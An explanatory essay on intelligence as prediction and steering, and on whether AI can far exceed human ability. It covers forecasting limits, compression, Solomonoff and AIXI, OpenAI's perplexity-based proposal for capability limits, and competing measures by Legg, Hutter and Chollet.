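# Intelligence as finding patterns and completing tasks, and how far AI can exceed human ability

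## What it means to ask whether people are near a limit

Intelligence is the ability to notice patterns and use them to complete tasks. By this definition, a person, a crow or a computer program can be intelligent, whether or not it is conscious. Researchers have proposed more formal definitions, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that none is generally accepted. The plain definition is enough to ask whether people already find and use patterns about as well as anything could, or whether machines could do it far better.

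The question is fairly new. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asked whether the brain, as it evolved, had approached a hard limit on its ability to process information. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how neurons encode information, told the magazine that not even science fiction had raised the question.

A ceiling is a level of performance that nobody can exceed, and several different things can set one. The thinker may be too slow or forgetful, the available facts may not settle the answer, or the task may allow nothing better than what people already do. More intelligence helps a great deal in some of these cases and not in others.

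### What sets a ceiling

Most people who try to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads lose their place early on, because the schoolbook method takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and a long column of running totals. They have all the information they need and learned the method as children, but they lack speed and memory. With pencil and paper, most will eventually get the answer.

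Even the best human calculators work within this limit. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* lists Aaryan Shukla as the record holder. In December 2024 he finished the ten problems in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds each. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers involves 64 single-digit products, so Shukla did the equivalent of about four a second, plus the additions. An ordinary computer chip multiplies ten-digit numbers in a few billionths of a second.

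Human behaviour may be this slow in general. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed many activities and estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second in total, while behaviour puts out about 10. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second by choosing one action over another. For typing, it is the number of characters per second multiplied by how unpredictable each character is. Only the choice of key counts, because pressing the same key harder produces the same text.

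The figure of 10 is in dispute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. The estimates also come from people acting through their bodies, so the limits of fingers and tongues may partly explain the low figure.

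Calling a coin toss is hard for another reason, which is lack of information. A person or machine that knows nothing about the throw will be right half the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips from 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coin landed with its starting face up 50.8% of the time. An earlier physics model had predicted roughly this bias, because a coin wobbles slightly in flight, which keeps the starting face uppermost for a little longer. A guesser who sees the starting face can therefore make about eight more correct calls per thousand, and a more intelligent guesser could not do better from that fact alone.

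More information would improve the predictions, though. For one of the 48 flippers, the coin landed on the side it started on 60% of the time over 2,800 flips, so knowing who is flipping helps. And because a coin in the air follows Newtonian mechanics, an observer who could measure its initial speed and spin precisely enough could predict nearly every toss.

In statistics, irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) define it precisely in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. When a group of cases have identical recorded facts, a predictor, human or machine, cannot tell them apart and must give them all the same answer. If squared error is the measure, the best answer is the group's average outcome, and the spread of real outcomes around that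 average is the irreducible error. Any gap between the predictor's answer and the group average is learning error, which a better method can shrink. Averaged over all the groups, the two parts add up to the total expected error.

Lundberg and colleagues applied this to a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of American children at age 15. The entrants had 12,942 survey responses for each child, covering birth to age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Interviews with 40 of the families suggested why. One boy, called Charles in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 and reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he could play video games. This happened years after the last survey response, so nobody could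 have found it in the data. Still, 0.19 is not the ceiling. The entrants had only 2,121 children to learn from, so some of the shortfall is probably learning error.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that nobody can say how much prediction error is irreducible. Calling error irreducible only means that it can't be reduced with a given set of information, and later researchers may measure things that present ones cannot. The paper opens with the intellect that Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force and every position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. Unlike Laplace, Yan and Rahal think some true randomness will remain that no research can remove, but they see no way to measure how much.

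Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, limits how well anyone can play, because every game without mistakes ends in a draw. A player can avoid ever losing by trying eight rules in order, starting with completing a line and then blocking the opponent's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used these rules in a program in 1972. According to *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children’s Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993), children also play by rules, and they add new ones one at a time. A careful child who has learned all eight will draw against a supercomputer. In 1952, Sandy Douglas wrote a program that played perfectly on EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, and faster computers since then have not been able to play any better.

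Even in tic-tac-toe, the limit depends on how one states the task. If the aim is to beat careless opponents as often as possible, and not merely to avoid losing, there is a little room for improvement, because opening in a corner leaves the opponent only one safe reply out of eight. In multiplication, people can reach the limit on accuracy but not on speed. A patient person with a pencil can get the same correct answer as a computer, but takes many billions of times longer.

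Most real tasks run into more than one of these limits, and the lowest one determines how much extra intelligence can help. The limits also interact. For example, a better thinker who can predict only 50.8% of coin tosses might think of filming the thumb to get more information about each toss.

### The ceilings that AI could meet

Ord's August 2026 paper is about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. People who study the idea generally expect the process to level off, and Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which it might.

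The highest limit is that of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner, Ord writes, "would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it might face hopeless prediction problems wherever a system is chaotic or contains other agents. In the essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye explains that chaos limits weather forecasting because each further day of reliable forecasts requires exponentially finer measurements of the starting conditions, and at some point nobody can build the instruments.

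An optimal reasoner could also lose unbalanced games, such as Nim. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of three, four and five, the first player can force a win by taking two from the heap of three. A person who has learned the method and moves first will beat any opponent, however intelligent.

Ord's other ceilings are lower. One comes from resources. The sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and if a mind that drew on the whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that drew only on the sun, nothing would reach that level for a very long time. Hardware may stop progress sooner, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Algorithms may do the same, since the best possible neural network may get much less out of a given amount of computing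 than some other design would. Training data could also run short, particularly for skills that people cannot put into words. Finally, the process might stall before any of these points because of some weakness in the AI system that began it.

Most of these are limits on the thinker, so a new kind of chip or algorithm could raise them. It would not change the limits on an optimal reasoner. Ord complains that people discussing intelligence explosions sometimes implicitly assume the process would continue up to those limits, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational, when the process might level off well below that.

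### Whether a limit exists and whether people are near it

Ord's list gives good reason to think that limits exist, but it doesn't show how high they are or how close people are to them. Similarly, the fact that nothing can travel faster than light has no bearing on whether sprinters could run faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point about AI in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence runs into bottlenecks and plateaus, but deny that this gives any reason to expect a limit close to the human range, the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance. Raye lists many things that no mind could ever do, but likewise grants that there is "a great deal of room above us". Equally, the absence of an upper limit would not show that people have much left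 to gain from greater intelligence. They might already have most of the benefit, if each further step brought less than the one before.

It also matters whose limit is meant. Scientific American asked about intelligence that runs on neurons. Even if people are near the top of what neurons can do, machines may not face the same limit.

For prediction, at least, the distance from a limit can be measured. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes dividing the improvement a model achieves by the largest improvement the information allows. Someone who sees the starting face of every coin but uses it only half the time would call 50.4% of tosses correctly. The starting face permits 50.8%, so this person has made half of the possible improvement over blind guessing. Measuring the whole throw would permit a near-perfect score, and compared with that, the same person has made less than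 1% of the possible improvement.

Outside prediction, there may be no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A rating is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. When the ratings of chess programs rise in a straight line, their strength grows exponentially. Whether a human champion is "close" to the best program therefore depends partly on whether one compares ratings or strength, and intelligence in general has no measure as well defined as either.

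It is often easy to tell whether people are near the limit on a single task. They are at it in noughts and crosses and far from it in mental arithmetic. The disagreement is over which of these the important tasks resemble, and whether it makes sense to combine tasks into one overall measure. Some see much room above the human range because the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, as If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* puts it, and that also think better. Others expect little room where it matters because the practical value of more intelligence will cap out, a view Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *The Three AI Pills*. Some deny that there is any single scale on which a machine could stand above people in general. Others maintain that human minds are already universal, able in principle to understand whatever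 any mind could, so machines might surpass them only in things like speed and memory.

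## Intelligence as finding patterns and completing tasks

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by what it does, in the same way that we define an engine. A rocket, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common, but all are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent, whatever goes on inside it.

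They divide that work into prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one is about to observe, and it shows how well a system finds patterns. Steering means bringing about a chosen result, or completing a task. The stock market is an example of prediction in a narrow field. Share prices predict the performance of thousands of companies better than any one person can, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by judging Bank of America better than the market did, but that was a single company. Stockfish, a chess program, is an example of steering. It checkmates human opponents whatever they try.

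Many people would hesitate to call a stock market intelligent, and there are rival definitions of intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) refers to a collection of more than 70 from philosophy, psychology and AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mind if people use the word differently elsewhere. They chose their definition because mathematicians already know a good deal about both kinds of work.

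Mathematically, good predictors tend to agree. As two systems with the same information improve, their predictions become more similar because they are checked against the same world. Almost any program that learns to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will come to expect blue, grey or black, however it was designed.

People who are good at steering events toward their goals need not share any goals. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. If Alice ends up with a pineapple pizza, nobody can tell whether she ordered well without knowing that she hates pineapple. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows, roughly, that anyone who pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if guided by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth. Observation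 can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utility function is.

Aesop's fox is an example of this waste. He leaps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides they are sour, letting his failure at steering distort his prediction of how they taste. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher later offers to sell him the grapes for almost nothing, and he refuses. Either he wanted the grapes and should have bought them, or his leap was wasted effort.

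Prediction and steering are harder to separate in practice than in the theorem. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material behaves has to plan an experiment, and may have to change the plan halfway through if the magnets turn out to be too weak. Some steering skills are also useful for any goal, just as driving lessons are useful to people going to different places. Still, the distinction affects what a limit on ability can mean, because the available information sets the same limit for every predictor, while a limit on steering exists only once someone has chosen the goal.

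### Scoring a forecast

Awarding forecasters points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards overconfidence. Suppose that four days in five are dry in some town, and a forecaster who knows only this gives a probability of dry weather every morning. Always answering 100% earns 0.8 points a day on average, while an honest 80% earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (If Anyone Builds It gives 0.64 in its version of this example because it leaves out the last term.) A system trained on this score would learn to claim certainty about everything.

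The log score removes the temptation. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Using base two and reversing the sign turns the score into a penalty measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit if the forecast gave 50% to what happened, 0.32 bits if it gave 80%, and 2.32 bits if it gave 20%.

| Forecast of dry weather | Cost if dry (bits) | Cost if wet (bits) | Average cost when 80% of days are dry |
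|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.34 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The honest forecast has the lowest average loss. Forecasting a 99% chance of dry weather lowers the loss by almost a third of a bit on each dry day but raises it by more than four bits on each wet day, making the average loss higher than that of a 50% forecast.

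No forecaster with the same information, however intelligent, can achieve an average loss below 0.72 bits. The average loss of any forecast is that of the honest forecast plus a nonnegative penalty for departing from it. For the 99% forecast, the penalty is 0.62 bits. Lundberg and colleagues divided squared error in the same way. Here, the 0.72 bits are the irreducible error, and the penalty is the part that a better method could remove.

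Better information lowers the minimum average loss. If a barometer reads high on half of all days, and all of those days are dry, then 60% of the other days must be dry, since 80% of days are dry overall. A forecaster with the barometer can have a loss of zero on the high days and an average loss of 0.97 bits on the rest, which averages 0.49 bits across all days. Someone who did not know about the barometer might mistake these better predictions for greater intelligence.

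Other scores, such as squared error, also reward honest forecasts, but only the logarithm also gives the same total however the question is divided. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a day will be dry, and a 90% chance that it will be warm if it is dry. The chance that it will be both is then 72%. If the day turns out dry and warm, the penalty is 0.47 bits for a single forecast, or 0.32 plus 0.15 bits for two. One can therefore score a whole book as one large prediction or as a long series of small ones, and the total will be the same.

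### From prediction to compression

Bits measure the space needed to record what happened. This idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. A diary that records each day as 1 for dry and 0 for wet takes one bit a day. Someone who knows that 80% of days are dry can write a shorter diary by recording days in pairs and giving the most common pair the shortest code. Two dry days become 0, dry then wet becomes 10, wet then dry becomes 110, and two wet days become 111. If each day's weather is independent of the last, this takes an average of 1.56 bits per pair, or 0.78 bits a day.

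Coding longer runs of days together brings the average as close to 0.72 bits per day as you like, but never below it. Ten thousand days would then take about 7,200 bits instead of 10,000. A code designed by someone who believed that 99% of days were dry would take about 13,400, so a bad enough theory of the weather compresses the record less well than no theory at all. Any predictor can be used to compress data in this way, and any compressor implies a set of predictions.

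According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thought of the model's main training stage as compression. To predict text it has not seen, a model must have found some of the structure in the text it has seen.

The diary's author knew about one pattern, the share of dry days. An ideal predictor would find any patterns in the data without being told about them. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, described such a predictor in 1964. His method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight of two to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. To forecast the next symbol, the method adds up the weights of the programs that would produce each possible symbol.

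More than one program can produce the sequence 0101010101. One writes 01 over and over, so its next digit is 0. Another writes 01 five times and then only 1s, so its next digit is 1. If the second program needs ten more bits to describe the change, it gets 1/1,024 of the first program's weight, and the combined forecast from the two programs gives 0 a probability of 99.9%. This weighting is a precise form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

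If a program of 1,000 bits can calculate the true probabilities behind the data, Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to have a total loss at most about 1,000 bits higher than that of a forecaster who knew those probabilities from the start, however long the sequence. Over a million forecasts, that is at most about a thousandth of a bit each on average. The method would do no better than anyone else on tosses of a fair coin, because even knowing the true probabilities doesn't help predict them.

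Nobody can build this predictor, because some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A real machine can only approximate it by searching through some of the possibilities in the time it has. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a pattern that takes few bits to describe in one language may take more in another. The choice of language makes little difference when there is enough data, but it can change the answer for a short sequence.

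### Perplexity as a measure of AI

Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict text. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of writing, and developers adjust it to improve its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The pretraining loss is the average log score per token with the sign reversed, so a lower loss means better prediction.

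Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices. It is two raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A model with an average loss of one bit has a perplexity of 2, which means it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. At three bits the perplexity is 8. The weather forecaster's 0.72 bits give a perplexity of 1.65.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tests each model on company code that it has kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70,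 but doesn't know what they will be.

The post does not give the base of the logarithm, but if it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, a model at 0.99 typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and one at 0.76 gives it 47%. This small gain multiplies with each token, so the better model gives a thousand-token passage of code a probability about 10 to the power of 100 times higher. To do that, it must have found many regularities that the older model missed, from naming habits to the programmer's goals.

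In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Broader indexes of AI ability did not change in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length before they finish an answer. That would affect their test results but not their perplexity.

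Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit, they regard perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ and, when combined with other tests, as the most promising basis for such limits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki's post set no first limit and no date.

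### What perplexity leaves out

Much of what makes recent models useful comes after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki's proposal, Jared Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

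OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, yet it scored only 137, according to Kaplan's figures as reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. A limit on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

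Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Ivanov used the perplexity and release dates of 19 downloadable reasoning models to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued if perplexity had not changed. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

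OpenAI concedes much of this. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without reducing its perplexity. He presents perplexity as a measure of what pretraining produces, from which other methods draw out particular abilities. But even as a measure of pretraining, perplexity is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He asks how much of the later jump in mathematical ability came from better prediction, since everything else was improving too.

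The choice of text also affects the result. Toby Ord has suggested that the recent steep fall may partly reflect how OpenAI measures it, because newer models train more heavily on code and the company tests them on code. Ivanov's downloadable models give some evidence against this, since using web pages instead of code hardly changed the findings. Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into different tokens. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would allow comparisons between models that use different tokens, but companies would still need to share a test.

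No predictor can reach a loss of zero, because programmers make some choices that can't be predicted from the earlier code. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from these choices, so it is unclear how much predictors can still improve. Shannon met the same problem in 1951, when he asked people to guess the next letter of English passages. He could only narrow the lowest possible loss to between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

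Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68. That removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. This is plausible because the last patterns left to find may be the hardest, but they could also be obscure habits of OpenAI's programmers that are useless for anything else.

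Perplexity is an odd measure for comparing machines with people. When Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of web text in 2022, people did worse than even small language models that could do very little else well. People do not normally practice predicting tokens, and their ability to run a company or repair a boiler would hardly affect their score. A developer could use perplexity to limit how far a model advances beyond earlier models. To limit how far it exceeds people, someone would still have to find out what models can do at each level of perplexity and compare that with what people can do.

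Developers could also cheat. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z would get infinite perplexity at the first Z in the test, however capable it was at everything else.

### Measuring how well a system completes tasks

The obvious way to measure task completion is to choose some tasks and count the successes, but the result then depends on the choice. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by including every task that a computer could simulate. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

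Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ (mu), responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The rewards supply the missing goal by defining what counts as success. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.

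K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer. The environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), as in Solomonoff's method, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. The symbol Σ (sigma) means adding everything up, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1.

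A toy version has three environments. In the first, the same one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button alternates. The third is noughts and crosses, with a reward for not losing. If their complexities are 2, 3 and 4 bits, far lower than any real program's, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. One agent, the specialist, plays noughts and crosses perfectly but presses buttons at random. The other, the learner, quickly notices which button gives the reward but plays noughts and crosses poorly.

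| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same button always pays | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Paying button alternates | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.0625 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | 0.34 |

A plain average would give both agents the same score, 0.67. The weighted total favours the learner because it does well in the simpler environments. This ranking seems reasonable, but it depends on the reference computer. On a machine with noughts and crosses built in, the game might take 2 bits to describe and the unchanging button 4 bits. The specialist would then score 0.34 and the learner 0.23. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in the full theory too, a perverse enough choice of reference computer can make almost any behaviour look intelligent.

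Once the reference computer is fixed, the measure has a maximum, which is reached by an agent Hutter calls AIXI. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of each possible course of action. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far and gives simpler ones more weight, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise the average that the formula calculates.

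Even AIXI would not get every reward. For example, two environments might look identical at first, though one rewards only the left button and the other only the right. Whichever button an agent presses first will be wrong in one of them. The maximum achievable score therefore allows for rewards lost while the agent learns which environment it is in, and in some environments a wrong first move reduces its rewards permanently.

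AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason as Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter concludes that no agent in a world governed by computation can reach the maximum, although agents can get closer and closer. He compares this with chess. Like noughts and crosses, chess has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but searching them all is impractical, so players may never reach perfect play.

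A maximum of this kind restricts machines less than it might appear to. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. If the program is scored by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score rises to infinity. He thinks the original scale is more sensible, since a player at 0.999 seems only slightly worse than a perfect one. But he allows that among very capable competitors a tiny advantage might decide who wins everything, as a fraction of a second does in a race.

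Hutter asks whether people might already be "near-optimal goal achievers". Behaviour that looks foolish often makes sense once one knows what the person wanted, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they appear. He doubts that they are close to the maximum but can't rule it out. The formula can't settle the question because nobody can calculate the maximum or test a person in every computable environment.

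### Whether bought skill counts

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can get a program to almost any level of skill at a known task, either by writing the solution into it or by supplying enough training data. The program's skill may therefore reflect the developer's intelligence more than its own. In 2019, for example, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself, whereas the champions had been playing for a few years.

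Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each task, his measure takes how far the test situations go beyond anything the training could have prepared the system for, and divides this by the sum of the relevant knowledge the system started with and the relevant experience it received. Each quantity is a fraction of the information in a full solution, although experience can add up to more than 1 if a system needs the same lesson repeatedly.

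Suppose the difficulty of going beyond the training is 0.5, and two systems both start with relevant knowledge of 0.1. One reaches the required skill after experience worth 0.4, and the other only after 4.9. Leaving out some further weights in Chollet's formula, the first has an intelligence of 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 on this task and the second 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1, although both now perform equally well and would get the same score on a measure of results alone.

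By this standard, people may still compare well with machines that outperform them. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is not quite fair, since a child also learns from sight and touch and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet would count what evolution provides as prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to quantify it. In 2026 he argued that intelligence in his sense has an optimal level that no system can exceed.

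People who care mainly about results can reply that how a skill was learned makes no difference to its effects. A patient with a rare disease wants the correct diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor who learned from two cases or a program that learned from two million. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with engines supports this reply. An engine that burns a lot of fuel is still an engine, and it will win the race if it is powerful enough. Fuel economy is also worth measuring, but it is separate from power.

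The reply works best for tasks that stay the same. Nobody can collect two million examples of a war that has not yet started or a disease that appeared last week, so a system that deals with them must learn from little data, and efficiency becomes part of getting results. The Legg-Hutter measure already partly reflects this, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it is learning. But unlike Chollet's measure, it doesn't adjust for what the agent knew at the start.

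How far machines might exceed people can therefore depend on how intelligence is defined. If it is measured by results, a machine can get ahead by training on more data than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. The same machine may still be well behind people in efficiency, and how far a machine could exceed them by that measure depends on how much can be learned from the few examples a person gets.

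### Finding patterns without a human yardstick

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles, called ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Human designers chose patterns that people find natural, such as symmetry and counting. This makes ARC suitable for comparing machines with people, but less suitable for finding out how far a machine could surpass them.

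The computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues designed a test called SuperARC to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard. It applies the ideas behind Solomonoff's predictor. A system sees a sequence of digits and has to continue it, which tests prediction, or write a program that generates it, which tests what Zenil calls abstraction. A short program that captures the rule earns more credit than one that just prints the sequence. For 0101010101, "repeat 01 five times" shows that the system has found the pattern, while a copy of the ten digits does not.

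Grading the answers requires knowing how simple each sequence is, which no program can calculate in general. Zenil's group estimates it for short sequences by running huge numbers of very small programs and counting how often each sequence comes out. Sequences that many small programs produce count as simple. The testers can generate as many new sequences as they like, so a model can't easily succeed by remembering answers from its training data.

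The language models the group tested in 2025 did poorly. They often printed the sequence instead of finding a rule, and newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. The group's own method, built on the same theory, beat the models on short binary sequences. But it had an advantage because it searched for exactly the kind of pattern that scores well on the test, and much more capable language models have appeared since.

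The test also depends on which small programs it uses. Like Legg and Hutter's reference computer, they determine which patterns count as simple, and for very short sequences that choice can affect the ranking. A high score would show that a system is good at recovering short rules from strings of digits. But most of the patterns people use, such as signs that a friend is upset or a bridge is about to fail, are mixed with a lot of noise, and the shortest program that generates them may be far too long for anyone to find.

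## The case that there is much room above people

Those who think machines could far surpass people usually start with the limits of the human brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) notes that all human thought depends on the brain, including the thinking people do in groups and with the help of technology. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its cells signal slowly and sometimes fail, and its memory, input and output are limited. Other brains or machines could lack some or all of these constraints. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks it very likely that such systems could learn, reason and solve problems much better than people, whose abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit".

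Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and explaining. A system could be strong in some of these and weak in others, but he thinks one system can still be more intelligent overall than another. Houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack.

We can measure the brain's constraints and confirm that computers escape several of them. Concluding that computers can therefore think much better than people requires an inference, because removing a constraint helps only if it was limiting performance. A larger working memory would make most people better at mental multiplication, but it would not improve the play of an adult who is already perfect at noughts and crosses. Carlsmith supports the inference by pointing out that ability varies greatly among people and between species, and that machines already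 outperform people at some tasks.

People can communicate only a little at a time, and this limit may have helped them. N. Lawrence suggests that it leads them to form deep, simplified models of the world, an idea that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss in *From AGI to ASI*. A machine that exchanges information much faster may not need such models, and so might never learn to make them. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, reply that training on human writing seems to pass on at least some human abstractions. Engineers could also limit a machine's communication if that turned out to be useful, whereas nobody can remove the limit on people.

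### DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan for advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats progress beyond human ability as a serious possibility. Under its "no human ceiling" assumption, AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. The paper makes three claims in support of this assumption, each backed by a different kind of evidence.

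One claim is that machines already beat everyone at certain tasks, such as chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. This evidence is direct, and a single example refutes the idea that machines can never exceed people at anything. But it is weak evidence about other tasks, since calculators passed people at arithmetic decades before any machine could hold a conversation.

Shah and colleagues also claim that AI systems are becoming more general, and they expect superhuman ability to spread to more tasks as a result. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-4 and its successors can write programs, translate and describe pictures without separate training for each. The forecast extrapolates from a trend, and in early 2025 nobody had yet shown that one system could be both general and superhuman at difficult work. The superhuman systems were mostly specialists, and the general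 systems were still well below experts on many tasks. That gap has since narrowed. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system as examples of what the leading systems can now do.

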